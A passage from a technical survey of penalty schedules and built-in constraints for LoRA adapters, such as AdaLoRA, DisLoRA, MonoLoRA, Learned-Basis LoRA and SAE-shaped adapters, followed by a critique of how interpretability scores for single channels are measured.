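Neither the card nor the paper compares different weights or schedules, so these settings are an example and not a recommendation. Without such a comparison, it is also unclear whether the penalties contributed to the adapters' circuits.

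### Constant weights

The simplest schedule is a constant weight. With a squared penalty, the pressure still weakens as the violation gets smaller, because the gradient shrinks with it.

In AdaLoRA, Zhang and colleagues start with random $P$ and $Q$ and set $\Lambda$ to zero. As with $B = 0$ in ordinary LoRA, the task at first gives the directions in $P$ and $Q$ no gradient, so the orthogonality penalty acts on them unopposed. On the SST-2 sentiment task, with a constant penalty weight of 0.1, both parts of the penalty fell to around 0.001 early in training.

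This happened before AdaLoRA started to remove channels. The method begins with about 1.5 times as many channels as it will keep, scores their importance during training, and sets the strengths of the least important ones to zero. Zhang and colleagues want the directions to be orthogonal before removal starts, so that the channels don't depend on each other and removing one disturbs the update less. They tested this by training AdaLoRA with and without the penalty on SST-2 and MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

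| Trainable parameters | SST-2, no penalty | SST-2, penalty | MNLI, no penalty | MNLI, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 95.41 | 95.64 | 90.37 | 90.65 |
| 0.16% | 95.10 | 95.80 | 90.34 | 90.68 |
| 0.32% | 95.30 | 96.10 | 90.56 | 90.66 |
| 0.65% | 95.10 | 96.10 | 90.43 | 90.77 |

The penalty helped slightly in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on SST-2's development set, which has 872 sentences, so a gain of one point is about nine sentences. Adding the same penalty to plain LoRA lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 94.95% to 94.61% at both sizes with a direct comparison, and changed accuracy on MNLI by less than 0.1 points. The benefit in AdaLoRA therefore seems to depend on the method later removing some of the channels.

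*SORSA* also keeps its orthonormality penalty at a fixed weight. Llama 2 7B solved 56.03% of the GSM8K maths problems after training with SORSA, 53.07% with PiSSA and 42.30% with LoRA. PiSSA, like SORSA, is based on the singular vectors of the pretrained weights, so the gap between those two is a better indication of what the penalty might add, though the methods may differ in other ways.

### Rising weights and cubic curves

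Schedules that increase a penalty's weight during training became common in work on variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress data into latent variables and then reconstruct it. Their loss combines the reconstruction error with a KL divergence, which grows as the distribution of the latent variables moves away from a fixed reference distribution. If the KL term has a large weight from the start, the model may leave some latent variables unused, because an unused variable adds nothing to that term. KL annealing starts the weight near zero and increases it, so that the latent variables become useful before the penalty is strong.

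β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a constant β to encourage disentanglement, led to a schedule of a different kind. Instead of changing the weight, it changes a target capacity $C$:

$$L = L_{reconstruction} + \gamma\,\lvert KL - C\rvert$$

Training raises $C$ from zero, which gradually allows the latent variables to carry more information. This schedule relaxes the constraint over time, whereas KL annealing tightens it, though both aim to make the latent variables useful.

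The cubic curve has a separate origin, in pruning. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, gradually set the smallest weights of a network to zero. If $s_i$ and $s_f$ are the initial and final shares of zero weights, the share after a fraction $p$ of the pruning period is

$$s = s_f + (s_i - s_f)(1-p)^3$$

A network that starts with zero sparsity reaches 87.5% of its final sparsity halfway through pruning. Zhu and Gupta argue for pruning quickly at first and then slowing down, because the network has many redundant connections at the start and fewer as pruning proceeds. They also recommend coordinating pruning with the learning rate. If the learning rate is too low, the network can't recover from the damage, and if it is too high, the weights may not have settled enough to tell which ones matter.

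They demonstrated the recovery on InceptionV3, an image classifier. When they pruned 87.5% of its weights, accuracy nearly collapsed partway through training, then recovered almost as quickly. Final accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 78.1% for the unpruned network. Pruning half of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

AdaLoRA applies the same curve to its number of channels. It keeps the starting number $b_0$ for $t_i$ steps, reduces it, and then trains with the final number $b_T$ for the last $t_f$ steps. During the reduction, the intended formula is presumably

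$$b(t) = b_T + (b_0 - b_T)\left(1 - \frac{t - t_i}{T - t_i - t_f}\right)^3$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. The printed version also subtracts $t_f$ in the numerator, which must be a mistake, because the number of channels would jump above its starting value when the reduction began. In a run that goes from 864 channels to 576, the corrected formula leaves 612 halfway through. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method first explores many possible channels and then concentrates on the most important ones.

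These reasons don't apply as well to penalties as they do to pruning. Random directions in a large space are already almost orthogonal, so an adapter has little overlap to remove at the start, when a fast cubic rises most steeply. Pruning also switches connections off, which can cause a collapse if done suddenly, whereas a penalty moves weights gradually even at full strength. There may be other reasons for TopKLoRA's cubic, but the card gives none.

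### Falling, cyclical and penalty-first schedules

A falling schedule uses a strong penalty to arrange the channels, then removes it so that training on the task can refine them. This could work in a plain LoRA adapter, where undoing the arrangement would not lower the task loss, though later updates may still disturb it. It is riskier with TopK selection, because if the arrangement raises the task loss, training will move away from it once the penalty is gone. Learned-Basis LoRA avoids this by switching to a frozen basis.

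A cyclical schedule repeatedly lowers the penalty weight to zero and raises it again. In a VAE, latent variables that are not yet useful can become useful during the low phases. In an adapter, these phases could let a channel take on a new function that a constant penalty would have discouraged. If a run ends in a low phase, it may lose some of the separation it had gained.

The most extreme option is to minimise the penalty before training on the task. An orthogonality penalty can be minimised without any training by starting from orthogonal directions. DisLoRA (She et al.) takes its starting directions from the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix. One can also decorrelate a linear adapter's activations in advance by computing the covariance of the layer's inputs on sample data and choosing $A$ accordingly.

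Both shortcuts are limited because they ignore the task. Many sets of channels are orthogonal or uncorrelated before fine-tuning, and nothing indicates which will match the functions the adapter will learn.

### Setting a target instead of a weight

Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, argue that hand-made KL annealing doesn't carry over well from one model or dataset to another, so each new case needs an extensive search. Their alternative, GECO, minimises the KL term while keeping reconstruction error within a limit the user sets, and adjusts the balance between the two automatically.

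The same approach for an adapter would minimise the penalty $R$ while keeping the task loss below a limit $\kappa$:

$$\min_{A,B}\;\max_{\mu \geq 0}\; R + \mu\,(L_{task} - \kappa)$$

Suppose an adapter trained without a penalty reaches a loss of 1.15, and we accept a loss of up to 1.16. While the loss is above 1.16, the multiplier $\mu$ grows and training puts more weight on the task. Once the loss falls below 1.16, $\mu$ shrinks and training puts more weight on separating the channels.

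The main advantage of setting a quality target is that the user chooses a quantity they understand. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) argues that, in VAEs, adjusting the parameters of a latent space is abstract, whereas the effect of a quality target is visible in the reconstructions. Similarly, "at most 1% worse on the task" is easier to justify than "a decorrelation weight of 0.05".

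The method still has its own settings. In *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (2021), GECO keeps a moving average of the gap between the reconstruction error and its target, giving the old average a weight of 99% at each step, and changes the multiplier by a millionth of the result. The multiplier has a lower limit, so the reconstruction error never counts for less than it would in the ordinary loss. The user still had to set a separate target for each dataset, such as −61,000 for one image dataset and −4,500 for another.

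One could also minimise the task loss subject to a limit on the penalty. This is useful if there is a clear requirement, such as a mean squared correlation below 0.01, but the limit has to be achievable. When TopK selects exactly 8 of 64 channels and uses them equally often, the on/off states have an average correlation of −1/63, and their summed squared correlations can't fall below about 1.02. If the limit were lower than that, the multiplier on the penalty would keep growing, and the penalty would eventually outweigh the task loss.

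DisLoRA adjusts the weights by a fixed rule without a target. She and colleagues observe that orthogonality losses and task losses often differ by orders of magnitude, which makes a fixed weight hard to choose. They compute the ratio $k = L_{ortho}/L_{task}$ and set

$$\alpha_{task} = \frac{e^{-k}}{e^{-k} + e^{-1/k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ortho} = 1 - \alpha_{task}$$

The total loss is $\alpha_{task}L_{task} + \alpha_{ortho}L_{ortho}$. The weight $\alpha_{ortho}$ is 0.00005 when the orthogonality loss is a tenth of the task loss, 0.046 when it is three tenths, and 0.5 when the two are equal. The rule therefore penalises small violations very little and large ones heavily.

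They compared this rule with a fixed weight of 0.00005 by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight commonsense reasoning tasks.

| Rank | Average accuracy, fixed weight | Average accuracy, adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.0 ± 1.1 | 85.5 ± 1.3 |
| 16 | 85.4 ± 1.3 | 86.1 ± 1.0 |
| 32 | 85.2 ± 1.4 | 86.2 ± 1.4 |

The adaptive rule did better than the fixed weight at every rank, but each gain is smaller than the reported standard deviations. The two rules also differ in how strong the penalty is, not just in whether it adapts. The fixed weight equals the adaptive one at $k = 0.1$, but at $k = 0.3$ the adaptive weight is about 900 times larger. She et al. report that the task weight stayed above 0.9, which allows $k$ to be as high as 0.39. The adaptive rule may therefore have done better because its penalty was stronger for much of training. Testing several fixed weights would settle this.

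The rule doesn't remove the scale problem either, because it uses loss values rather than gradients. If the orthogonality loss were 10 times larger, for instance because the code summed its terms instead of averaging them, $k$ would rise from 0.1 to 1 and the weight from 0.00005 to 0.5.

### Starting early or late

The argument for starting a penalty late is that channels need to learn something before they can be usefully separated. Early in training, an adapter's correlations reflect its random read directions and the base model's activations, so a decorrelation penalty will act on those. Early estimates of which channels matter can also be misleading. DisLoRA, for example, trains for the first third of its steps before choosing eight directions to emphasise, and She and colleagues recommend a longer wait for complex tasks. Zhu and Gupta begin pruning only after a few passes through the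 data, or start from a trained model. However, both methods delay a selection rather than a penalty.

The argument for starting penalties early is that channels become harder to change as training continues. Under TopK selection, a channel with a small initial advantage receives more training and may keep its lead. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, in *Come Together, But Not Right Now*, report that LoRA often gets stuck in poor solutions close to its starting point. Their method, CoTo, randomly switches adapters off and gradually increases the probability that each is active. If adapters do stay close to where they began, a penalty introduced late will act on channels that are already mostly fixed.

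The learning rate strengthens this argument. Masiak and colleagues raised it for the first 5% of training and then lowered it along a cosine curve. On that schedule, the first quarter of the steps accounts for about 44% of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last quarter for about 3%. A penalty that begins in the last quarter can therefore move the channels very little unless its weight is large enough to dominate the task gradient. It is better to time a penalty by the summed learning rate that remains than by the number of steps.

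Raising the penalty gradually over the first quarter of training is a plausible compromise, since the task can begin to shape the channels while the learning rate is still high enough to rearrange them. No direct evidence shows that this schedule is best for interpretability. The AdaLoRA and DisLoRA comparisons measured accuracy, the VAE schedules were designed for other models, and none of these sources reports a controlled experiment comparing how well people understand the channels that different penalty schedules produce.

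A comparison of penalty schedules would have to separate the effect of timing from that of amount, because a penalty that starts earlier and stays on usually also applies more pressure in total. The runs would need the same total penalty, weighted by the learning rate, and the same data, with several seeds for each schedule. Even then, the best schedule for a plain LoRA adapter might not suit one with TopK selection, where early choices affect which channels get trained.

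## Can a built-in constraint replace a penalty?

A constraint can replace a penalty when the adapter can be built so that the desired property always holds, such as orthonormal write directions or a limit on active channels. There is then no penalty weight to tune, but the constraint may exclude the adapter that performs the task best. The constraint also doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the channels, and most papers on constrained adapters report accuracy without testing whether people can.

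### What a constraint costs

Suppose the task loss is lowest when two write directions have a cosine of 0.6, and rises by $(c-0.6)^2$ at any other cosine $c$. Adding the penalty $\lambda c^2$ moves the minimum to $c = 0.6/(1+\lambda)$.

| | Cosine | Increase in task loss |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.60 | 0 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Penalty, λ = 9 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Constraint, c = 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

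No finite weight brings the cosine all the way to zero. The constraint does, at the highest cost to the task.

Some constraints don't restrict what an adapter can compute, such as requiring orthonormal write directions in a plain LoRA adapter. TopK selection does, since the rank-64 adapters of Masiak and colleagues process each token with only a rank-8 slice. The most extreme constraint is to give the adapter a single channel, which leaves no second channel for it to overlap with.

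### Non-negative updates

*Beyond Interpretability* introduced MonoLoRA in 2024 to make LoRA updates more monosemantic. It applies a ReLU, written $\sigma$, before, inside and after the bottleneck. With $A$ for the read directions and $B$ for the write directions, the layer's output becomes

$$Wx + \sigma(B\,\sigma(A\,\sigma(x)))$$

MonoLoRA guarantees that no channel has a negative activation and that the update never lowers any coordinate of the layer's output. The second guarantee rules out useful solutions, because MonoLoRA can't suppress an output coordinate the way an ordinary adapter can.

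The outer ReLU also makes single channels harder to interpret, because a channel's effect on the output depends on what the other channels write. Suppose channel 1 writes (3, −1) and channel 2 writes (−2, 2). Their sum is (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Deleting channel 1 leaves (−2, 2), which the ReLU turns into (0, 2). The deletion therefore removes (1, −1) from the output, although the channel wrote (3, −1).

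The experiments fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on SST-2 or on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers. A second model then scored how harmful the fine-tuned model's responses were, with lower scores meaning less harm.

| Training data | Method | Task score | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | No fine-tuning | 88.65 | 4.83 |
| | LoRA | 92.78 | 7.90 |
| | MonoLoRA | 94.84 | 3.53 |
| Dolly | No fine-tuning | 10.21 | 4.83 |
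| | LoRA | 14.08 | 6.12 |
| | MonoLoRA | 14.48 | 6.04 |

MonoLoRA did clearly better on SST-2, but the differences on Dolly are small and the figures have no error bars. The paper's only evidence that its updates are monosemantic is sparsity. Between 37% and 46% of the intermediate activations were zero, whereas a ReLU applied to values symmetric around zero would set half of them to zero. Keeping 8 of 64 channels sets at least 87.5% to zero. The paper didn't test what any of the adapter's channels respond to.

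Its image experiments show more clearly that a constraint can help or hurt, depending on label noise. Requiring non-negative features during pretraining lowered a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 54.5% to 52.8% when the labels were correct. When 90% of the labels were noisy, it raised accuracy from 35.7% to 44.9%. The constraint evidently ruled out some useful solutions along with many that fit the noise.

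### A write basis frozen partway through training

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, let the adapter find its write directions before constraining them. Their method, Learned-Basis LoRA, first trains an ordinary adapter. It then computes an orthonormal basis $U$ for the space that the columns of $B$ span, and sets $C = U^TB$, so that $B = UC$. From then on, it freezes $U$ and trains only $C$ and $A$:

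$$Wx + UCAx, \qquad U^TU = I$$

In 14 conversions, the switch left accuracy unchanged and altered the write matrices by at most 0.25%. Afterwards, the adapter can write only within the space spanned by $U$. This restriction comes from freezing that space, not from orthonormality.

Freezing too early can therefore do harm. Sato and colleagues trained for 400 steps in total and compared two switching times on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B:

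| Switch after | Qwen, at switch | Qwen, at end | Llama, at switch | Llama, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 37.1% | 31.5% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| 300 steps | 51.6% | 53.1% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

After 100 steps, the basis reproduces the current adapter exactly but may lack directions that the finished adapter needs. On Qwen, accuracy fell during the remaining 300 steps.

With the standard settings, the constraint had little effect on average accuracy across six reasoning benchmarks. On Qwen, Learned-Basis LoRA scored 61.2% and unconstrained LoRA scored 62.3%. On Llama, they scored 58.7% and 57.7%. The constrained adapters had 30% to 40% fewer trainable parameters. The averages combine two seeds, with at most 256 test questions per benchmark, which is too little data to establish which method is better.

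The choice of space matters far more than whether it is frozen. When Sato and colleagues replaced the learned basis with a random one at the switch, Qwen's final accuracy on GSM8K was 32.2%, compared with 57.0% when the learned basis was kept. The untrained model scored 32.4%. The replacement probably erased nearly everything the adapter had learned, since a random basis kept only 0.6% of the update's squared size in a related test on a fully trained adapter. Sato and colleagues, however, describe the run as continuing from the same trained state.

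*Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) varied the overlap between a frozen write basis and the directions that an unconstrained LoRA learns. More overlap gave better accuracy, and an overlap of a quarter closed most of the gap with the unconstrained adapter. However, these bases used information from previous training runs, which a basis chosen in advance would not have.

Learned-Basis LoRA also gives a reason to hope that an interpreter needs to inspect only a few directions. On GSM8K with Qwen, keeping two directions per matrix gave 55.5% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for eight. Deleting one direction from a late attention matrix lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. In the other five combinations of model and benchmark, deleting the most important direction lowered it by between 0.8 and 9.6 points.

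However, the important directions depend partly on the choice of axes, since rotating $U$ and adjusting $C$ to match leaves the output unchanged. Sato and colleagues report mixed results with rotated bases and conclude that the concentrated effect is stable but no particular set of axes is. In all six combinations, the most important direction was the first in its matrix's basis, which suggests that the procedure for building the basis influenced the result. Sato and colleagues also don't describe what the directions do. The method therefore fixes where an adapter can write without establishing what each channel means.

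### Separate spaces for task information and the rest

FVAE-LoRA, from *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025), tries to separate kinds of information instead of directions. It replaces $A$ with a small network that turns the layer's input $x$ into two random vectors, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Only the first affects the model's output:

$$Wx + Bz_1$$

A decoder uses both vectors to reconstruct $x$ during training. The aim is for $z_1$ to hold what the task needs and $z_2$ the rest. At each adapted layer, training maximises

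$$\alpha\,E[\log p(x\mid z_1,z_2)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q_1\,\Vert\,p_1) \;+\; \delta\,E\!\left[\log\frac{p_2(z_2)}{p_1(z_1)}\right]$$

alongside the usual task objective. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the distribution of $z_1$, written $q_1$, close to a standard normal distribution $p_1$. The third is meant to drive the two vectors apart, using a second normal distribution $p_2$ centred at 1.5 in every coordinate. If both reference distributions have variance 1, the expression inside its expectation equals

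$$\tfrac12\lVert z_1\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert z_2 - 1.5\rVert^2$$

Training therefore pulls $z_2$ towards 1.5 and pushes $z_1$ away from zero. This separates the vectors by location, but they could still carry the same information. For example, if $z_2$ were a shrunken copy of $z_1$ moved to 1.5, the third term would be close to its best value for that $z_1$.

The only guarantee is that $z_2$ never reaches the model's output. The separation of content depends on loss terms, so FVAE-LoRA combines a constraint with a penalty. An ablation on six image classification datasets suggests that the constraint wasn't enough by itself:

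| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 87.39% |
| Two latent spaces, standard VAE loss | 86.43% |
| Two latent spaces, KL terms multiplied by 10 | 87.29% |
| FVAE-LoRA | 89.53% |

Two latent spaces with a standard loss did slightly worse than LoRA. The full loss did better than all the alternatives, though it has more weights to tune.

On seven commonsense reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B, FVAE-LoRA averaged 87.8%, ten points above LoRA. HiRA, another LoRA variant, reached 87.4% without separating the latent information, so FVAE-LoRA's lead over LoRA is weak evidence that the separation caused the improvement.

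The most relevant tests used images with misleading backgrounds, such as waterbirds usually photographed over water. If $z_1$ held only task information, the model should still recognise a waterbird over land. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose on all three datasets, from 54.8% to 62.0%, from 75.5% to 75.9% and from 40.0% to 43.3%. The standard deviations reached 8 points, so the evidence is modest. The tests also evaluate $z_1$ only as a whole and don't examine what any of its 16 coordinates represents. The paper states that it isn't trying to disentangle the underlying factors in the data.

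### Adapters shaped like sparse autoencoders

*STAN*, short for Sparse Adaptation, gives the adapter the shape of a TopK SAE:

$$Wx + \frac{1}{k}\,D\,\mathrm{TopK}_k(Ex)$$

The encoder $E$ maps the input to a high-dimensional latent space, and the columns of $D$ are the write directions. At most $k$ latents contribute on any input, but different inputs can use different ones, so the updates as a whole aren't limited to one small subspace. The formula resembles TopKLoRA's but has no ReLU, so TopK can select negative latents when fewer than $k$ are positive. A latent may therefore push in opposite directions on different inputs.

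With DeBERTaV3-base, STAN beat LoRA on all seven language tasks listed, by 0.7 to 5.9 points. STAN's reported MNLI scores are 93.0% with RoBERTa-base and 89.2% with RoBERTa-large. One of these figures may be a misprint, since the larger model would be expected to score higher. Training a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model with STAN took about 20 GPU-hours, compared with 10 for LoRA, and used 18% more memory.

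The project's description calls the latent features interpretable and "more semantically decomposed" but reports no interpretability score. *Sparse Fine-Tuning of Transformers for Generative Tasks* applies a similar approach to image generation. It builds fine-tuned features from a few entries in a learned dictionary and treats each entry's coefficient as a measure of its importance, but the coefficient doesn't show what the entry represents.

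Better evidence for TopK comes from models that use it from the start. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) built TopK selection into a language model's own layers and tested 100 random neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to classify 20 new examples. Its accuracy was 86.6%, a relative improvement of 43% over an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies about 61% for the ordinary model, compared with 50% for guessing. An adapter may benefit less, because the frozen model around it still uses its original representations.

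### Adapting a model to a fixed dictionary

Instead of constraining the adapter's channels, one can constrain the activations that later layers receive. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, insert a trained SAE after one layer and freeze it. The later layers then receive only the SAE's reconstruction. If $y$ is the original model's next-token distribution and $\hat y$ is the distribution with the SAE in place, they train LoRA adapters to solve

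$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\Vert\,y)$$

While the SAE stays in place, everything that passes through that point is a sum of dictionary directions plus a constant. If researchers used the SAE only to inspect the original activations, there would also be an unexplained remainder.

Inserting the SAE introduces reconstruction error, which makes the model predict text less well. Chen and colleagues measure this as the loss gap, the difference in cross-entropy loss with and without the SAE. Across Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and SAEs of different sizes and sparsities, the adapters closed 30% to 55% of the gap after training on 15 million tokens. An adapter on just the next layer achieved 88% of the reduction available from adapting all later layers, so much of the repair may be fairly simple. However, the loss increased on 37% of tokens.

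Chen and colleagues also measured how useful the features were before and after adaptation, using Gemma-2-2B with a TopK SAE. Higher scores are better on every measure except absorption.

| Measure | SAE only | SAE with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.289 | 0.314 |
| Isolated effect on one class | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.732 | 0.760 |
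| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Absorption | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The features became somewhat more useful for changing the model's behaviour but no easier to describe. This is unsurprising because the SAE was frozen, so its features could change only if the activations entering it changed. The method helps a model perform better when its activations pass through an existing SAE, so the model's interpretability depends on how good that SAE already was.

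The adapters are ordinary LoRA, with the same freedom to mix channels. They are also trained to imitate the original model, not to perform a new task. Miller and colleagues used a similar arrangement to train on new data in their maths experiments.

Adjusting the SAE may be simpler than adjusting the model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) placed a small adapter directly after an SAE and got about 60% of the improvement available from fine-tuning the SAE itself. Adding the adapter to an already fine-tuned SAE gave little further improvement. These adapters were smaller than those of Chen and colleagues, so the comparison may understate how much adapting the model can help. Fine-tuning the SAE leaves the model unchanged, but any existing descriptions of the SAE's features would need rechecking.

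A looser approach uses a dictionary only to choose where training starts. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) selects SAE features related to safety, builds a low-rank subspace from them and initialises an adapter there. It reports a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning, but later updates can still leave the subspace. The paper proves that SAE features can identify the right subspace with arbitrarily small error, but the proof assumes that the features are monosemantic, which an interpreter would need to check.

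### Noise along one chosen direction

*SONI* (Selective Orthogonalisation via Noise Injection) tries to separate one important direction from all the others without adding a term to the loss. During fine-tuning, it adds noise to a latent vector $h$ along a chosen direction $\hat v$ of length 1:

$$\tilde h = h + f(c)\,\varepsilon\,\hat v$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random number and $c$ is the cosine between $h$ and $\hat v$. The function $f$ is zero when the vectors are orthogonal or point the same way. It is largest when they are nearly aligned or point in opposite directions.

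The noise acts much like an orthogonality penalty. Suppose the model reads feature $j$ as $w_j \cdot h$, and $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$. The noise then adds an expected squared error of

$$f(c)^2\, s^2\, (w_j \cdot \hat v)^2$$

to the reading. With a squared-error loss, training can reduce this by making $w_j$ more orthogonal to $\hat v$. The usual penalty contains the same squared dot product, but SONI applies the pressure only to overlap with the chosen direction. It therefore guarantees orthogonality no more than a penalty does.

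The experiments used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. After fine-tuning, the chosen feature was orthogonal to the other surviving features, but two of the five had disappeared. Some loss was unavoidable because, in two dimensions, the directions orthogonal to the chosen feature all lie on one line, which has room for only two features pointing in opposite directions.

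SONI also worked in larger toy models with up to 1,600 features, but failed when more than about one feature was active per input on average. When other features are active alongside the target, the noise disrupts their reconstruction, and the target direction can shrink. This is a serious obstacle for language models, since one sentence can involve grammar, a place and several people at once. None of the experiments used a language model or tested whether the separated feature was easier to interpret, steer or remove.

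### Adding a penalty to TopK

A constraint and a penalty can also work together. TopK was originally a replacement for a sparsity penalty, but *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds such penalties when training TopK SAEs on embeddings from three image models.

Let $a$ be the activations after a ReLU but before selection, and $z$ the activations that TopK keeps. The mask $m$ is 1 for every unit that TopK selects at least once in the batch and 0 for the rest. The two penalties, averaged over the batch, are

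$$R_1 = \lVert m \odot (a - z)\rVert_1, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\lVert m \odot a\rVert_1}{\lVert m \odot a\rVert_2}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $R_1$ adds up the activations that TopK discards. In ordinary TopK training, a unit that narrowly misses selection on an unrelated image gets no reconstruction gradient from that image. $R_1$ lowers its activation there, so it is less likely to be selected on similar images.

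$R_2$ favours concentrating the activations on a few units. Its square is the effective number of active units, calculated with the same formula as the effective number of experts in use. For example, activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give about 2.6. Like a correlation, $R_2$ doesn't change when the model shrinks all the activations by the same factor.

The table gives results on ImageNet with $k = 64$. The monosemanticity score measures the similarity between images that activate the same unit, and class purity is the share of those images from the unit's most common class.

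| Image model | Penalty | Variance explained | Monosemanticity | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 0.824 | 0.464 | 0.150 |
| | R₁ | 0.824 | 0.505 | 0.207 |
| | R₂ | 0.826 | 0.483 | 0.164 |
| SigLIP2 | None | 0.827 | 0.576 | 0.240 |
| | R₁ | 0.828 | 0.591 | 0.267 |
| | R₂ | 0.830 | 0.575 | 0.242 |
| ViT | None | 0.808 | 0.239 | 0.127 |
| | R₁ | 0.810 | 0.309 | 0.174 |
| | R₂ | 0.824 | 0.289 | 0.156 |

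Across two datasets and three values of $k$, $R_1$ improved average monosemanticity in all 18 comparisons and reduced explained variance by at most 0.001. The monosemanticity score uses the same image model that produced the embeddings, so it isn't fully independent. Class purity relies on human labels and also improved in every case, which makes the result more convincing.

Reducing $k$ can also make features more selective, but it worsens reconstruction. For CLIP on ImageNet, reducing $k$ from 64 to 32 without a penalty raised monosemanticity from 0.464 to 0.498 but lowered the variance explained from 0.824 to 0.775. Adding $R_1$ at $k = 64$ raised monosemanticity to 0.505 without lowering the variance explained. In five of the six combinations of image model and dataset, the penalised SAE at $k = 64$ scored higher on monosemanticity than the unpenalised one at $k = 32$.

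Without the mask, $R_1$ increased the number of dead units in one SAE from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192, because it kept pushing down units that received no opposing gradient. Penalising the selected activations as well damaged reconstruction much sooner and lowered peak monosemanticity. Jacquier and colleagues introduced each penalty only after the first 10 of 50 training epochs, so that the SAE could first learn a useful reconstruction. They didn't report results for an earlier start.

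This is good evidence that TopK and a penalty can complement each other in an SAE. TopK limits how many units act on an image, while $R_1$ also influences the units that were nearly selected. The same penalty would be easy to add to a TopK adapter, but it might conflict with the soft gate of Masiak and colleagues. That gate trains unselected channels only while their activations are positive, and $R_1$ pushes those activations towards zero. A hard mask would avoid this conflict, so the combination would be simpler to test there.

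## Do single channels become easier to understand?

An orthogonality penalty probably doesn't make single channels easier to describe, since it has left explanation scores for single SAE features roughly unchanged. There seem to be no published scores that compare adapter channels trained with and without any of the three penalties. Weaknesses in the scores would also limit what such a comparison could show.

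### How researchers score a channel

To score a channel, researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the channel's activation on every token. A language model then reads extracts that strongly activate the channel and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. Finally, a judge, usually also a language model, uses the explanation to predict where the channel is active in new extracts. The score measures how accurate these predictions are.

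*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes three versions of this last step. In detection, the judge decides whether any token in an extract activates the channel. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in an extract activate the channel. In simulation, the judge predicts the channel's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

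A common score for yes-or-no predictions is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating extracts the judge accepts and the share of inactive extracts it rejects. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. If a judge given the explanation "French text" accepts 45 of 50 activating extracts and 5 of 50 inactive ones, the balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a careful version of this procedure. The explanations and the tests come from separate sets of articles, and both include weak and strong activations. To make the test harder, some of the inactive extracts are ones on which a feature with a similar write direction fires. Two language models each write explanations and judge the other's.

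The method needs some changes for adapters. A channel in a plain LoRA adapter has a nonzero activation on almost every token, and the activation can be negative, so "inactive" requires a threshold and the two signs may need separate explanations. TopK selection solves this, but a channel active on 12.5% of tokens would still be active somewhere in about 99% of 32-token extracts if tokens were independent. Detection would then have almost no inactive extracts to use, so it would be better to ask about individual tokens.

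### What a high score can hide

Strong activations tend to be easier to interpret than weak ones. Paulo and Belrose showed people four extracts that activated an SAE feature and one that didn't, and asked them to find the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% when the activations were among the strongest. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. An explanation based only on the strongest activations may describe only part of what a channel does.

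A channel can also fail to fire on texts that fit its explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activated each feature. Of the 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded about 79% of the features they sampled, for firing too rarely or for not firing on shortened versions of their own examples. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples.

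The opposite problem occurs when a feature also fires on texts that its explanation doesn't cover. *FADE* (2025) reports a Llama 3.1 8B feature whose description scored 0.77 on another group's measure but had very low purity, meaning that many of the feature's strong activations had nothing to do with the described concept. A polysemantic channel can score well if the test examples mostly show one of its meanings.

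Vague explanations can score well too. Suppose a channel fires only on French, and its explanation is "text in a foreign language". If 2% of the inactive extracts are in other foreign languages, a perfect judge following this explanation scores 0.99. If all the inactive extracts are in German or Spanish, the same judge scores 0.5. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that detection can't establish whether an explanation identifies one feature or fits a whole group. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that detection favours slightly broad explanations. Another test is to have a model write texts from the explanation and check whether they activate the feature. This favours slightly narrow explanations, so it helps to use both tests.

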